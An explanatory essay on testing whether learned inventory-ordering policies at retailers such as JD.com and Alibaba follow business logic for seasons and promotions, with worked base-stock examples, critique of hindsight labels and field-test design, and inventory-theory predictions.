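# Checking a learned policy's decisions against business logic such as seasons and promotions, and what the checks establish

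## What a consistency check asks of a learned policy

A policy is a function that takes the current situation and returns a decision. A learned policy is one that a computer has fitted to data or trained by reward. Retailers now use learned policies to decide how much stock to order, what to promote and what to charge. Their staff also have expectations about good decisions, for instance that sunscreen orders should rise in spring and that stock should build up before a promotion. These expectations are business logic, and a consistency check tests whether a policy's decisions agree with one stated expectation.

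Stock ordering is a good place to start because large firms have published descriptions of their systems. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), from Amazon, presented an early large-scale system of this kind. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) cites others at JD.com and Alibaba. By October 2025, Alibaba's policy was setting orders for every product the company itself sells on its Tmall site.

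### From stock figures to an order

Suppose, for example, that a supermarket chain orders one brand of coffee once a week. The coffee is a stock-keeping unit (SKU), the retailer's term for a single product that it counts separately. A neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, computes how many packs to order today. Its inputs, together called the state, are recent sales, the packs in the warehouse, the packs already on order, the date and the promotion plan.

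Maggiar and colleagues split the state into variables the policy's decisions cannot affect, such as customer demand, and variables they do affect, such as the stock level. The split matters when reading a log of past orders, because high stock in early November may result from a large order the same policy placed in October. The log therefore mixes the policy's responses to the world with its responses to the effects of its own earlier orders.

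Lead time is the delay between placing an order and receiving it, and it is why a sensible order has to account for future demand. Suppose the coffee has a lead time of 10 days and the chain orders every 7 days. Today's order arrives in 10 days and the next one in 17, so the stock in the warehouse and in transit, including today's order, has to last 17 days.

The classical answer is an order-up-to level, also called base stock: a target for stock on hand plus stock on order, with each order topping the total up to it. If daily demand is independent from day to day and follows a normal distribution, the textbook level is

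S = μ(R + L) + zσ√(R + L)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of daily demand, R is the number of days between orders and L is the lead time. The factor z sets the safety margin. It is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability b/(b + h), where b is the cost of one unit of unmet demand and h the cost of one unit left over.

Suppose the coffee sells an average of 20 packs a day, with a standard deviation of 8, and a missed sale costs nine times as much as a leftover pack. Then z is about 1.28, and the level is 340 packs for expected demand plus 42 for safety, or 382. With 102 packs in the warehouse and 140 already on order, the chain orders 382 − 242 = 140 more.

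Retailers often express such a quantity in inventory days, the number of days of expected demand it covers. The 140 packs are 7 inventory days. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on JD.com's ordering model, uses this unit because it puts salt and refrigerators on one scale. But the unit can hide the build-up for a promotion, depending on which demand figure is used. Suppose a sale will add 200 packs to demand, so the right order becomes 340. Dividing 340 by the recent average of 20 a day gives 17 inventory days, a clear spike. Dividing it by a forecast that already includes the sale still gives 7, so the build-up doesn't show on a chart.

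### Two ways to train the network

One way to set the parameters is imitation. The firm first collects a reference order, or label, for each of many past situations. An optimisation model has computed this order or an expert has chosen it. A training program then adjusts the parameters until the network's orders are close to the labels. In symbols, it looks for the function f that minimises the sum of ℓ(f(x), a\*) over past situations x, where f(x) is the network's order, a\* is the reference order and ℓ measures the gap between them.

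Reinforcement learning can do without labels. The network places orders inside a simulator that replays recorded demand day by day. The simulator adds each delivery when it falls due, subtracts the day's demand until the shelf is empty, and charges for missed sales and for leftover stock. The program changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the total charge. (The two methods combine easily: Zhao and colleagues imitate first and reinforce afterwards.)

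Replaying history in this way is valid only to the extent that the chain's orders do not change what customers want, which is roughly true of coffee. A second weakness is that a shop records only sales, so when a product runs out, the records do not show how much more people would have bought. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which describes Alibaba's system, estimates the missing demand by extrapolating from the time of day at which the product ran out. Training therefore uses estimated demand for a promotion that sold out early, and promotions are where a retailer most wants the figure to be accurate.

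Neither imitation learning nor reinforcement learning requires the network to learn the rule "stock up before a promotion". Imitation learning trains it to match the labels, and reinforcement learning trains it to keep costs low, by whatever computation works. If every past promotion fell in the same week of November, the network can time its stocking from the date alone and still get a perfect training score.

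### Why managers ask whether the orders make sense

A buyer can apply the base-stock rule by hand, subtracting 242 from 382 to get the order. Boute, Gijsbrechts and colleagues (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for inventory control*, contrast such rules with neural-network policies, which they call "notoriously difficult to interpret". These policies are hard to interpret because each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, and the next layer does the same with those results. The effect of the promotion plan on the order can therefore depend on the value of every other input. One of Alibaba's tests used 190 numbers to describe a product's circumstances, not counting its stock.

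For many purposes, good average performance makes a policy's inner workings a side issue. But Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign. Averages also mostly reflect ordinary weeks. When Xie and colleagues compared stock turnover across two years, they chose July and August because Tmall holds no major promotions then. This was a sensible way to keep the comparison clean, but it left almost no information about promotions. Alibaba also aims to retrain its policy every month and a half, so the same question arises again with each retraining.

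So managers check whether the orders make sense. Boute and colleagues expect firms to adopt these systems more readily once the systems explain the intuition behind each order. Researchers do a similar check against inventory theory, which predicts, for example, that a good policy buys fewer units as the stock on hand and on order rises. Maggiar and colleagues report that their learned policies reproduce many known properties of this kind.

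### Three claims about one November order

"The orders make sense" can mean at least three things, which require different evidence. Suppose the coffee goes on sale every 11 November. The order the chain places on 28 October arrives on 7 November and has to last until the next delivery on the 14th, so that order should include the extra stock.

The pattern claim is that recorded decisions follow the expected pattern over time. For the coffee, the claim is that the late-October order was much larger than the orders before and after it in each of the past four years. A log of past orders is enough to check this.

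The dependence claim is that the decision changes in the expected way when a given input changes. In the coffee example, the late-October order would shrink if someone removed the sale from the promotion plan and left every other input alone. A log is rarely enough to test this claim because the recorded inputs seldom change one at a time, so someone has to run the policy on an altered state.

The rule claim is that the policy computes its decisions by the intended rule and will therefore follow it in new situations. In the coffee example, the claim is that the policy adds the lift of any planned sale (the extra units the sale will bring) to the order that must cover it, so it would also order correctly for a sale in June, even though the chain has never held one then.

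Three invented policies show how some of the claims can hold while others fail. Each starts with 242 packs on hand and on order, and in an ordinary week orders enough to raise that total to 382.

- The calendar policy raises the level by 200 packs in the last week of October and ignores the promotion plan.
- The autumn policy raises the level by 200 when the plan lists a sale and the month is October or November.
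- The intended policy raises the level by the planned lift of whatever sale the order must cover, at any time of year.

| Packs ordered | November sale, lift of 200 (as in the log) | November sale struck from the plan | November sale, lift of 400 | June sale, lift of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar policy | 340 | 340 | 340 | 140 |
| Autumn policy | 340 | 140 | 340 | 140 |
| Intended policy | 340 | 140 | 540 | 340 |

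The three policies' orders are identical in the log, so a manager who plotted them would see the same reassuring November peak each time. The pattern claim holds for the calendar policy, but the dependence claim fails, because if the chain cancels the sale, it is left with 200 packs it doesn't need. The dependence claim holds for the autumn policy, since its order falls when the sale is no longer in the plan. The rule claim still fails for that policy, because it orders 200 packs too few for a deeper discount and doesn't prepare for June at all.

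Xie and colleagues list both seasonality and upcoming promotions among the inputs to Alibaba's network, so a network of this kind can base its decisions on either.

The rule claim does not fully guarantee the other two, because a policy can follow the intended rule perfectly and leave no November peak in the log. The coffee's order-up-to level before the sale is 582 packs. If the chain already has 600 on hand and on order, perhaps because September was slow, the correct order is zero, and the missing peak is evidence of ample supply. Where a policy exposes an order-up-to level, it is therefore often better to check that level than the order itself.

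How much the difference between the policies matters depends on how closely next year resembles the log. A chain that holds one sale a year, always on the same date and of the same size, loses nothing by running the calendar policy. But most retailers move, cancel and add promotions, and for them the difference starts to cost money.

### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a closely related distinction for explanations of language-processing models. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

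They give the deliberately absurd example of a system that highlights the words that supposedly drove its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions as a result. The explanations would be useful but entirely unfaithful, because the highlights have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answers.

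The terms apply to explanations, and an order for 340 packs isn't one. Somebody supplies an explanation when they look at the November peak and conclude that the policy ordered more because a sale was coming. That explanation is highly plausible because a good buyer would have reasoned that way, but it is false for the calendar policy.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and should play no part in deciding whether it is faithful, because people who could already tell how the model works would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to tests that score explanations against answers people have supplied, because those answers reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do. Business logic is a set of such ideas. An expert who approves a policy's orders has established that they are plausible, which has some value because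 an implausible order is often a real mistake. But her approval can't distinguish the three policies in the table, because they all produce the same orders.

Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is so demanding that researchers will probably never find a method that achieves it, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. It helps to ask the same questions about whether a policy follows a business rule. A network might handle promotions as intended for groceries that arrive within a week but badly for imports that take two months, or get small discounts right and large ones wrong. The claim that a policy follows promotion logic is therefore too coarse to test until someone specifies the products, lead times and discount sizes it covers.

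## The JD.com case: what was checked and what happened

Zhao and colleagues checked the reference decisions behind JD.com's ordering model against business logic, simulated the model's behavior during a promotion, and then let it place real orders. They report all three steps, so readers can compare what the check suggested with what the model later did. JD.com is one of China's largest online retailers and runs more than 1,500 warehouses. The project began in January 2025, offline tests ran from June to August, and the live test ran throughout September.

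### How the team built the model

ORPR stands for "OR-guided pretrain-then-reinforce". OR is operations research, the mathematics of planning decisions. Here it supplies the reference decisions that the network learns to imitate.

An optimisation model computes these decisions. For each product category i it picks a whole number of inventory days, vᵢ, that an order should cover. It looks for the choices that

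minimise Σ stock(i, vᵢ), subject to Σ loss(i, vᵢ) ≤ SALE × (1 − α)

where stock(i, v) is the value of the stock that category i accumulates if its orders cover v days, loss(i, v) is the value of the sales it misses, and SALE is the value of all sales in the period. Raising α tightens the cap on missed sales, so the model has to buy more stock.

The stock and loss figures come from a simulator that replays recorded demand once for each candidate value of v. On each ordering day, the simulator orders v times the recent average daily demand.

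The team searched for the value of α at which simulated turnover matched JD.com's actual turnover, rather than the value that gave the lowest cost. Turnover here is average stock divided by average daily demand, so fewer days mean less stock relative to demand. They chose α this way because a theoretically optimal solution might change turnover in some categories so drastically that managers would reject it.

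The network that imitates these decisions has about 0.93 million parameters, small enough to train in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Its inputs include each product's name, category, sales history and recent web traffic, a sales forecast for the next 90 days, and the turnover staff expect for the coming month. The team first trained it to forecast sales, because sales data are plentiful, and then to match the scarcer reference decisions.

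The paper lists no separate promotion plan among the network's inputs. Information about a coming sale can reach the network through the sales forecast, the date or the staff's turnover target. Testing the dependence claim on this model would therefore require changing the forecast.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. For each past situation, the network draws ten candidate orders, and training makes an order more likely if it scores above the average of the other nine. The score gives equal weight to the order's closeness to the reference decision and its result in a 31-day simulation. In the simulation, an order earns +1 if it beats the reference decision on both turnover and lost sales, −1 if it does worse on both, and 0 otherwise. A penalty keeps the network close to its earlier, imitation-trained version.

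### What the team checked

Zhao and colleagues checked the reference decisions for several kinds of business logic. Categories with fast, steady sales tended to receive fewer inventory days than those with slow or erratic sales, which received more as a buffer. For high-value products, the targets from January 2024 to May 2025 moved similarly across groups with steadier and less steady demand, and the researchers saw a "clear annual cyclicality". Stock also built up before the Chinese Spring Festival and Double 11, the shopping festival on 11 November.

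The most detailed example is a promotion on 9 September. The reference orders were large on 25 August, fifteen days ahead, close to the 12 to 14 days the company typically needs to prepare stock. By 1 September the orders were tapering off, and on 10 September, the day after the promotion, the model had switched to running stock down.

From these patterns, the researchers concluded that the decisions carry over from one period to another and that a network can learn "generalizable decision logic" from them. The second conclusion is about the network, but the check covered only the reference decisions and not the network's own orders, so it didn't show whether the network had learned such logic.

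In an offline comparison on 5,319 snack-food SKUs, the trained model's holding cost was 7% lower than that of the reference decisions, and its stockout cost was 14% higher. Its total cost was 5% above the reference and almost 10% below that of JD.com's existing system. The model imitated the reference decisions well overall, but it erred towards holding too little stock, which is the wrong direction before a promotion.

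The evidence for a yearly cycle is also thin. The seventeen months from January 2024 include January to May twice and every other month only once. A yearly cycle can't be distinguished from a one-off rise until it repeats, and Double 11 appears only once. The Spring Festival appears twice, and it moved from 10 February in 2024 to 29 January in 2025. If the build-up also moved twelve days earlier, the targets were following the festival rather than the calendar date, but Zhao and colleagues don't report whether it did.

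### Hindsight in the reference decisions

The reference decisions almost certainly used demand from after the ordering day, so the build-up before 9 September probably reflects that later demand rather than foresight. An order affects stock only after it arrives, so the simulator has to score it on the days that follow, using the recorded demand for those days. The score of an order placed on 25 August therefore depends partly on what customers bought on 9 September.

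Zhao and colleagues don't give the dates of each replay, but they write that the simulator determines the "realized performance" of every candidate and that they ran it for every product at every decision point. A replay of only the weeks before 25 August would also have contained no sign of the coming promotion, so it could hardly have produced the build-up they found.

For an earlier JD.com model, presented in *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues computed each label from later demand and from delivery dates, both of which they already knew. They openly describe the model as imitating the best decisions given "a perfect knowledge of the future".

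Their formula starts from two delivery dates: the order arrives on day v and the next one on day w. A unit that a customer will want on day s costs h for each day it waits on the shelf. If the unit is missing, the customer has to wait for the next delivery, and each day of that wait costs b. Stocking the unit is worthwhile as long as

h(s − v) ≤ b(w − s)

The label is the total demand from day v up to the last day that passes this test, minus the stock left on day v.

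Take the supermarket coffee again, with its sale on 11 November and b nine times h. For the order of 28 October, v is 7 November and w is 14 November. Even a pack that sells on 13 November passes the test, because six days on the shelf cost 6h and one day of shortage costs 9h. The label therefore covers all demand from 7 to 13 November, which is 140 packs of ordinary demand plus the 200 that the sale added. Of the 242 packs on hand and on order in late October, customers have bought 200 by 7 November, so 42 are left. The label is 340 − 42 = 298 packs. (The intended policy ordered 340. The difference is its safety stock of 42, which nobody needs when demand is known.)

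This calculation doesn't use the promotion plan. If a newspaper article had unexpectedly led customers to buy 200 extra packs on 11 November, the label would still be 298. A build-up in such labels shows only that demand later rose, and is no evidence that anything in the system responded to a planned promotion.

Hindsight is a legitimate way to make labels. Qi and colleagues chose it because finding the best order under uncertainty for every past situation would take far too much computation. The network receives only the information available on the ordering day, so it learns whatever part of the label that information can predict. Checking the labels can't replace checking the network, because the label reflects the actual sales of 9 September and the network has only a forecast of them.

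The team tuned α to reproduce real turnover, which may also have shaped the pattern because it guaranteed some agreement between the reference decisions and JD.com's usual stock levels. If they used one α for the whole period, the tuning set only the average level, but if they tuned it month by month, it would also have reproduced some of the timing of changes in stock.

The simulator converts inventory days into packs using recent average demand. That average is high just after a promotion, so the same number of packs equals fewer inventory days. Some of the drop on 10 September may therefore come from the conversion, although a good buyer would also order less after a sale.

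### How the trained policy handled a promotion

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained policy on data from one major promotion at JD.com, simulating stock and sales over 30 days. They compared three versions of the model with the company's existing system.

| Change against the existing system | Turnover | Holding cost | Stockout cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no reinforcement learning | −0.8 days | −2.9% | −14.7% | −10.0% |
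| With reinforcement learning | −1.0 days | −3.67% | −14.0% | −9.9% |
| With further tuning on expert decisions | −0.6 days | −1.47% | −17.6% | −11.2% |

All three versions beat the existing system. Reinforcement learning brought no benefit here. The researchers took its slightly worse result as a sign that the policy had become too conservative, but a gap of 0.1 percentage points in one promotion is weak evidence for that.

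The researchers' plot of orders for a single product is more informative. The expert-tuned version stocked up before demand surged, while the versions without expert tuning did not and ran out. The researchers report that stocking up in time reduced lost sales by 14%.

They attribute this to ordinary days dominating the data. Because the optimisation model aims for good results over the whole period, its guidance "regresses towards the mean" and holds back the large orders that a rare event needs. Tuning on a small set of expert decisions corrected this. The experts' orders also reflected a management priority missing from the optimisation model, which was to keep products available during promotions even at a higher holding cost.

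This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier check, in which the reference decisions built up stock in good time before promotions. Perhaps those build-ups were well timed but smaller than the experts wanted. Or they were large enough and the network failed to reproduce them, which would be unsurprising because it has to infer promotions from a sales forecast. In either case, the charts of the reference decisions did not reveal the problem. Comparing the network's orders with the reference decisions in the two weeks before the promotion would show which explanation is right.

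The expert-tuned version did better, but it is unclear whether it learned to stock up for promotions in general or only for events that resemble the experts' examples.

### Thirty days of real orders

From 1 to 30 September 2025, the model placed orders for 331 SKUs of meat snacks, egg snacks, and cakes and pastries, covering 3,899 SKU-warehouse pairs. JD.com's managers picked the products and favoured those for which staff rarely override the computer, so that human corrections would not interfere with the comparison.

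The researchers then used propensity score matching to find controls. They estimated how likely each product was to be in the test, given its turnover and demand, and matched each treated product with a similar untreated one from the same category. The existing system continued to place orders for the control products.

Over the month, the treated group's turnover was 5.27 days lower than the controls', and its holding cost was 29.95% lower. Its in-stock rate, the share of days without a stockout, was 2.29% higher. Retailers usually have to hold more stock to improve availability, so better availability with less stock is a good result.

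Matching on turnover and demand can leave other differences between the groups, so the team also used data from September 2024, when the existing system ordered for both. They took the treated group's change from one September to the next and subtracted the control group's change (difference-in-differences). The estimates shrank to 4.07 days for turnover and 0.47% for the in-stock rate.

If both comparisons cover the same products, subtraction shows that the treated group already had 1.20 fewer days of stock and a 1.82% higher in-stock rate in September 2024. About four-fifths of the apparent gain in availability therefore predates the new model. The published tables give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining 0.47% differs from zero. Holding cost rose by 3.7% in the treated group and by 22.05% among the controls. The treated group's cost was therefore about 15%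 lower than if it had grown as fast as the controls', which is half the original 29.95% difference.

Qi and colleagues had run a similar test in spring 2020, on 1,052 SKUs of tea sets, baking supplies and seasonings that JD.com's marketing and retailing staff had volunteered. Holding cost was 26.1% lower and stockout cost 51.7% lower than among matched controls, and both differences were statistically significant. A difference-in-differences analysis, with the month before the test as its baseline, reduced the gap in average holding cost from 211 to 113 but barely changed the gap in stockout cost, from 532 to 524.

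The choice of baseline matters for seasonal goods because the month before the test can fall in a different season. Using the same month a year earlier avoids most of that problem, but some festivals change date from year to year. The Mid-Autumn Festival, an important date for pastries, fell on 17 September in 2024 and on 6 October in 2025. Controls from the same category remove this difference only if the festival affects them as much as it affects the treated products.

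Zhao and colleagues call their gains causal. This is right only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the new model, and the orders for one group did not affect the other's results.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, study how such spillovers arise when products share limited warehouse space. Suppose a new system forecasts higher demand and so orders more. If the company tries it on half its products, those products take space from the other half, the controls, and look better partly because the controls do worse. That part of the gain disappears once every product uses the new system. In a simplified model with instant delivery, Chen and colleagues show that such tests tend to overestimate the benefit when the old and new forecasts differ mainly in their average level, but that the bias vanishes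 as the test grows if the forecasts differ mainly in the spread of their errors.

They also cite work on substitution, which can inflate estimates in the same way. A customer who finds one egg snack sold out may buy another. JD.com's controls came from the same categories as the treated products, which made them good matches but also likely substitutes. With only 331 SKUs in the test, the effect on warehouse space was probably small.

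### What a good month leaves open

Even if the new model caused the whole improvement, that would show only that its orders for these products that September led to less inventory and better product availability than the existing system's orders would have. The claim about rules also covers circumstances that did not occur that month.

The dates of the test limited what it could show about promotions. The team says stocking up for the 9 September sale begins around 25 August, a week before the new model took over. If 2025 followed that schedule, the old system placed the main preparatory orders for both groups. Some suppliers deliver within a week, so the new model could still have added stock in the first days of September. But its main task was to order less as the sale approached and passed, and a policy that is too conservative about stock does well at that.

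Zhao and colleagues also left the cost of missed sales out of the test because sales records don't show unmet demand. In the promotion study, expert tuning had affected this cost more than any other.

A monthly total can hide a fault even when it includes every cost. In the promotion study, the version with reinforcement learning but no expert tuning failed to stock up on the plotted product for the promotion, but its total cost was still 9.9% below the existing system's.

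A better result also doesn't show what kind of change in ordering produced it. At JD.com, the improvement came with less stock. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) describes field trials at another large online retailer, which lasted several months and covered thousands of products. One learned policy raised the retailer's reward, the overall score used to judge the policies, by 3.5% in one trial and 2.7% in another, but it held 11.1% and 3.3% more stock than the existing base-stock policy. A different learned policy cut stock by 15.2% with no clear effect on reward.

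Field trials are much better at exposing errors in a simulator. The researchers at the online retailer ran the data from the trial with the 15.2% cut through two simulators that made different assumptions about how deliveries arrive. Only one reproduced the actual stock levels in the warehouses. A policy trained in a faulty simulator could place orders that look sensible on a chart, and its fault might become visible only when real deliveries arrive.

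A bad month also would not disprove the claim that a policy follows a rule. A policy that adds exactly the planned lift for every sale will still overstock if marketing overestimated the lift, or run out if a supplier delivers late.

A longer field test helps only if circumstances change during it. As long as the date and size of the coffee's sale stay the same, a ten-year test would show no more difference between the costs of the calendar, autumn and intended policies than a one-year test.

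## Writing business logic down as predictions that can fail

JD.com's September build-up started 15 days before the promotion. Zhao and colleagues describe this as "precisely aligning" with the usual 12 to 14 days of preparation, but they state no tolerance, so a reader can't tell whether 8 or 25 days would have counted as a miss.

A policy can pass a check too easily if the manager decides what counts as a match after seeing the chart. Suppose a policy places an unusually large order in one week out of ten, for reasons unrelated to promotions. If she names one week in advance, the policy has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If she accepts a large order in any of the six weeks before the sale, the chance is 47%. She may not notice that she has widened the window, because the chart has shown her where the large order is. So she has to write down her expectation before she looks at the decisions.

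### What the prediction has to name

Suppose a supermarket chain sells 100 boxes of a certain chocolate in an ordinary week and 180 a week from week 48. A buyer expects the orders to follow the season. She first has to say which number she means, since the order and the order-up-to level move differently. A log usually contains only the order, but she can recover the level by adding the order to the stock on hand and already on order. (In a week without an order, this sum shows only that the level was no higher.)

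She then has to name a direction, a date and an amount, for example that the level will be about 94 boxes higher in week 46 than in week 45. The scope is the set of products and lead times the prediction covers. Exceptions are cases where the prediction doesn't apply, and she should be able to recognise each one without looking at the policy's order. A supplier's written limit on deliveries qualifies, but assuming that the order was right for some unknown reason doesn't, because that would excuse any order.

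Finally, she needs a failure threshold, which sets how large a miss must be, and in how many products, for the prediction to fail. She can get the date and the amount from inventory theory, which also helps her set the threshold.

### Timing and size from inventory theory

The textbook formula for the order-up-to level assumes that demand has the same distribution every day. Karlin (1960), in *Dynamic Inventory Policy with Varying Stochastic Demands*, dropped that assumption and showed that the best policy still has a single order-up-to level, or critical number, in each period, but that it can change between periods. Zipkin (1989), in *Critical Number Policies for Inventory Models with Periodic Data*, gave a simpler treatment of demand that repeats in a cycle and proved that such policies also minimise long-run average cost. With a yearly cycle and weekly orders, the policy is a list of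 52 order-up-to levels.

To calculate a level, the buyer needs to know which weeks it has to cover. Aviv and Federgruen, in *Stochastic Inventory Models with Limited Production Capacity and Periodically Varying Parameters*, charge each order with the costs that arise one lead time later, because the order can't affect anything sooner. With a lead time of L weeks, the level in week t therefore has to cover demand in weeks t to t + L. If demand is normal and independent from week to week, the level is

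Sₜ = (μₜ + … + μₜ₊L) + z√(σₜ² + … + σₜ₊L²)

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of each week's demand.

For the chocolates, let the standard deviation be 20% of the mean and the lead time be two weeks. The chain orders at the start of every week and wants a 90% chance that stock lasts until the next delivery, so z is 1.28. The last column below gives the order if sales match the forecast.

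| Week of order | Weeks covered | Expected demand | Safety stock | Order-up-to level | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45–47 | 300 | 44 | 344 | 100 |
| 46 | 46–48 | 380 | 59 | 439 | 194 |
| 47 | 47–49 | 460 | 70 | 530 | 191 |
| 48 | 48–50 | 540 | 80 | 620 | 190 |
| 49 | 49–51 | 540 | 80 | 620 | 180 |

The level has to start rising in week 46, two weeks before demand does, and it rises in three steps. The order jumps immediately to its highest value and then gradually falls. A buyer who expected orders to rise between weeks 47 and 48, when sales rise, would reject a correct policy.

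The shortage caused by a late increase suggests how strict to be about timing. If the policy first raises its level in week 47, the chain runs about 36 boxes short in week 48, even if demand is exactly as forecast. If it waits until week 48, the shortage over two weeks is 116 boxes. So even a one-week delay is a fault worth reporting.

The threshold for the order's size has to allow for chance, because each order also replaces whatever customers bought the week before:

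order in week t = μₜ₊L + change in safety stock + (last week's sales − last week's forecast)

In week 46 this is 180 + 14 = 194 boxes, give or take 20, which is how much sales typically vary in an ordinary week. A policy that ignores the season would order 100, with the same variation. A threshold halfway between, at 147, would wrongly fail a correct policy about 1% of the time and wrongly pass one that ignores the season just as often. Real forecasts also change from week to week, which adds variation, so the buyer should widen the margin if past forecasts have moved a lot.

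The same formula gives the expected response to a promotion. If a sale raises demand from 100 to 180 for one week, the level rises only 27%, from 344 to 439, but it stays there for three consecutive orders. Zipkin describes the optimal policy in general as "smoothing" fluctuations in the data, so a target that swings less than demand is not evidence that the policy has failed to account for the season.

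The predicted amounts depend on more assumptions than the predicted dates. *Optimal Policy in a Dynamic, Single Product, Nonstationary Inventory Model* gives conditions under which base-stock ordering is optimal and each period's level is easy to calculate. These conditions can fail, for example, when demand falls so steeply that leftover stock would exceed the next target. A good policy then lowers its level before the fall. Aviv and Federgruen also assume that customers wait for missing goods. Supermarket customers mostly don't, and Boute and colleagues note that with lost sales and a lead time the best policy generally has no simple form. The formula then tends to give a level that is somewhat too high, because unmet demand doesn't have to be filled later. But an order placed after week 46 still can't arrive by the start of week 48, whether or not customers wait.

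### A season that disappears in inventory days

Suppose the buyer had made her prediction in inventory days. If demand is level over the n weeks that an order-up-to level has to cover, and its standard deviation is a fixed fraction c of the mean, dividing the level by average weekly demand gives

S/μ = n + zc√n

The mean cancels out, so the target for the chocolates is 3.44 weeks, or 24.1 days, both in a quiet October and in the middle of the season. It stays the same even though the number of boxes rises by 80%.

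Between the two, the result depends on which demand figure the chain divides by.

| Week | Level in boxes | Days, using average sales of the past four weeks | Days, using this week's forecast | Days, using the average forecast for the weeks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 344 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| 46 | 439 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| 47 | 530 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 24.2 |
| 48 | 620 | 43.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
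| 49 | 620 | 36.2 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

All three columns describe the same correct policy. A manager who expects a seasonal peak would reject the policy if her chart used the last column. If it used the past four weeks' sales, she would see a peak, but the peak would fade by week 52 even if the season carried on. If demand rises and falls smoothly over the year, days based on recent sales are highest when demand is growing fastest and are back to normal when demand reaches its maximum.

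This makes the "clear annual cyclicality" in JD.com's reference decisions harder to interpret. Those decisions are order quantities in inventory days, so mean demand cancels out there too. A chain that orders weekly under steady demand orders 7 days' worth each time, in both June and December. Zhao and colleagues take the cycle as a sign that the model captures seasonality and promotions. It may, but higher demand alone would not keep the figure high all season. Demand could be relatively more erratic at certain times of year, suppliers could be slower, or promotions could cluster. The simulator's conversion of days into units and the tuning to past turnover could also have contributed.

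The flat line also depends on the spread growing in proportion to the mean. When many customers buy independently, the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the mean, so busy weeks are relatively more predictable. For a slow seller whose sales rise from 4 boxes a week to 7.2, the correct target then falls from about 28.8 days to 26.8, so a policy that holds fewer days of stock in high season can be right.

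### When the expected pattern is the wrong one

When the lead time is long, the large orders for a season can end before the season starts. Suppose the chocolates take eight weeks to arrive from abroad and sell at the higher rate only in weeks 48 to 52. The policy should then place its large orders in weeks 40 to 44. A chart that compares orders with sales week by week would make the policy appear to have misjudged the season.

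Something similar happens at the end of the season, even with the two-week lead time. The order placed in week 51 arrives in week 1, when demand is back to 100. The order-up-to level has to fall from 620 to 530, so the average order is 90 boxes, fewer than in an ordinary week, even though customers are still buying 180.

A central warehouse has its own season because its customers are the shops. If the shops start ordering more in week 46 and the warehouse's own deliveries take four weeks, its level has to rise in week 42. *Managing Inventory in Supply Chains with Nonstationary Demand* presents a model of how such changes pass along a supply chain. Microsoft has used the model to support monthly safety-stock planning, so a large firm can derive expectations this way.

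Limited capacity can move the peak in the target even when goods arrive immediately. Aviv and Federgruen calculated the best levels for a product with average demand of 30, 35, 50, 60, 40 and 25 units over a repeating cycle of six periods, and with no lead time. When the producer could make 100 units per period, the highest level fell in period 4, together with demand: 68 units, against 57 in period 3. When it could make only 45, the highest level moved to period 3, with 104 units against 96. (These figures are for one of the five demand distributions they tried, a moderately variable one.)

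Average demand in periods 3 and 4 totals 110 units, but the producer can make only 90 in that time. It has to make at least 20 units early, using the spare capacity of 15 units in period 1 and 10 in period 2. Production therefore stays close to 45 units in all four periods, and a chart of it shows a plateau where a buyer would expect a peak. The same can happen to a retailer whose supplier or loading dock can handle only a limited amount per week.

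Storage costs also matter. With a capacity of 50, the levels in periods 3 and 4 were equal when storing a unit cost as much as keeping a customer waiting for one. When storage cost a tenth as much, the levels were 125 and 116, because building up stock early was cheaper. Under the same capacity limit, a prediction about timing can therefore be right or wrong depending on whether the product is cheap to store, like tinned soup, or expensive to store, like frozen fish.

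A product near the end of its life needs a different exception. Aviv and Federgruen show that over a limited horizon, the best level depends on both the season and the number of periods left. If the chain will stop selling the chocolates in January, it has good reason to let the December target fall early.

A weak reaction to current stock isn't always a fault in a policy. Boute and colleagues cite a proof that, when missed sales are lost, ordering the same quantity every period comes close to the best possible result as the lead time grows very long. With such a long lead time, today's stock is a poor guide to what will be on the shelf when the order arrives. The proof doesn't justify ignoring a predictable season, however.

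### Whose expectation it is

The buyer's expectation may be wrong. Neale and Willems (2015), in *The Failure of Practical Intuition*, studied companies that set stock targets in days of forward coverage, meaning enough stock to meet forecast demand for that many days ahead. They found this to be the dominant method in practice, although textbooks prescribe others. At companies such as Kraft Foods, it led to excess stock before the high season and a sharp drop in service after it, which Kraft calls the "landslide effect".

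For the chocolates, a rule of always holding 3.1 days of coming demand gives the correct safety stock when demand is steady, but not when the season is about to start or end. The order of week 45 has to last through week 47, and the uncertainty in those weeks justifies only 44 boxes of safety stock. The rule sets aside 80 because it uses the demand of week 48. If the season ends with week 52, the order of week 50 needs 80 boxes to cover the uncertainty through week 52. The rule sets aside only 44 because it uses January's demand, and the chance that stock lasts falls from 90% to 76%.

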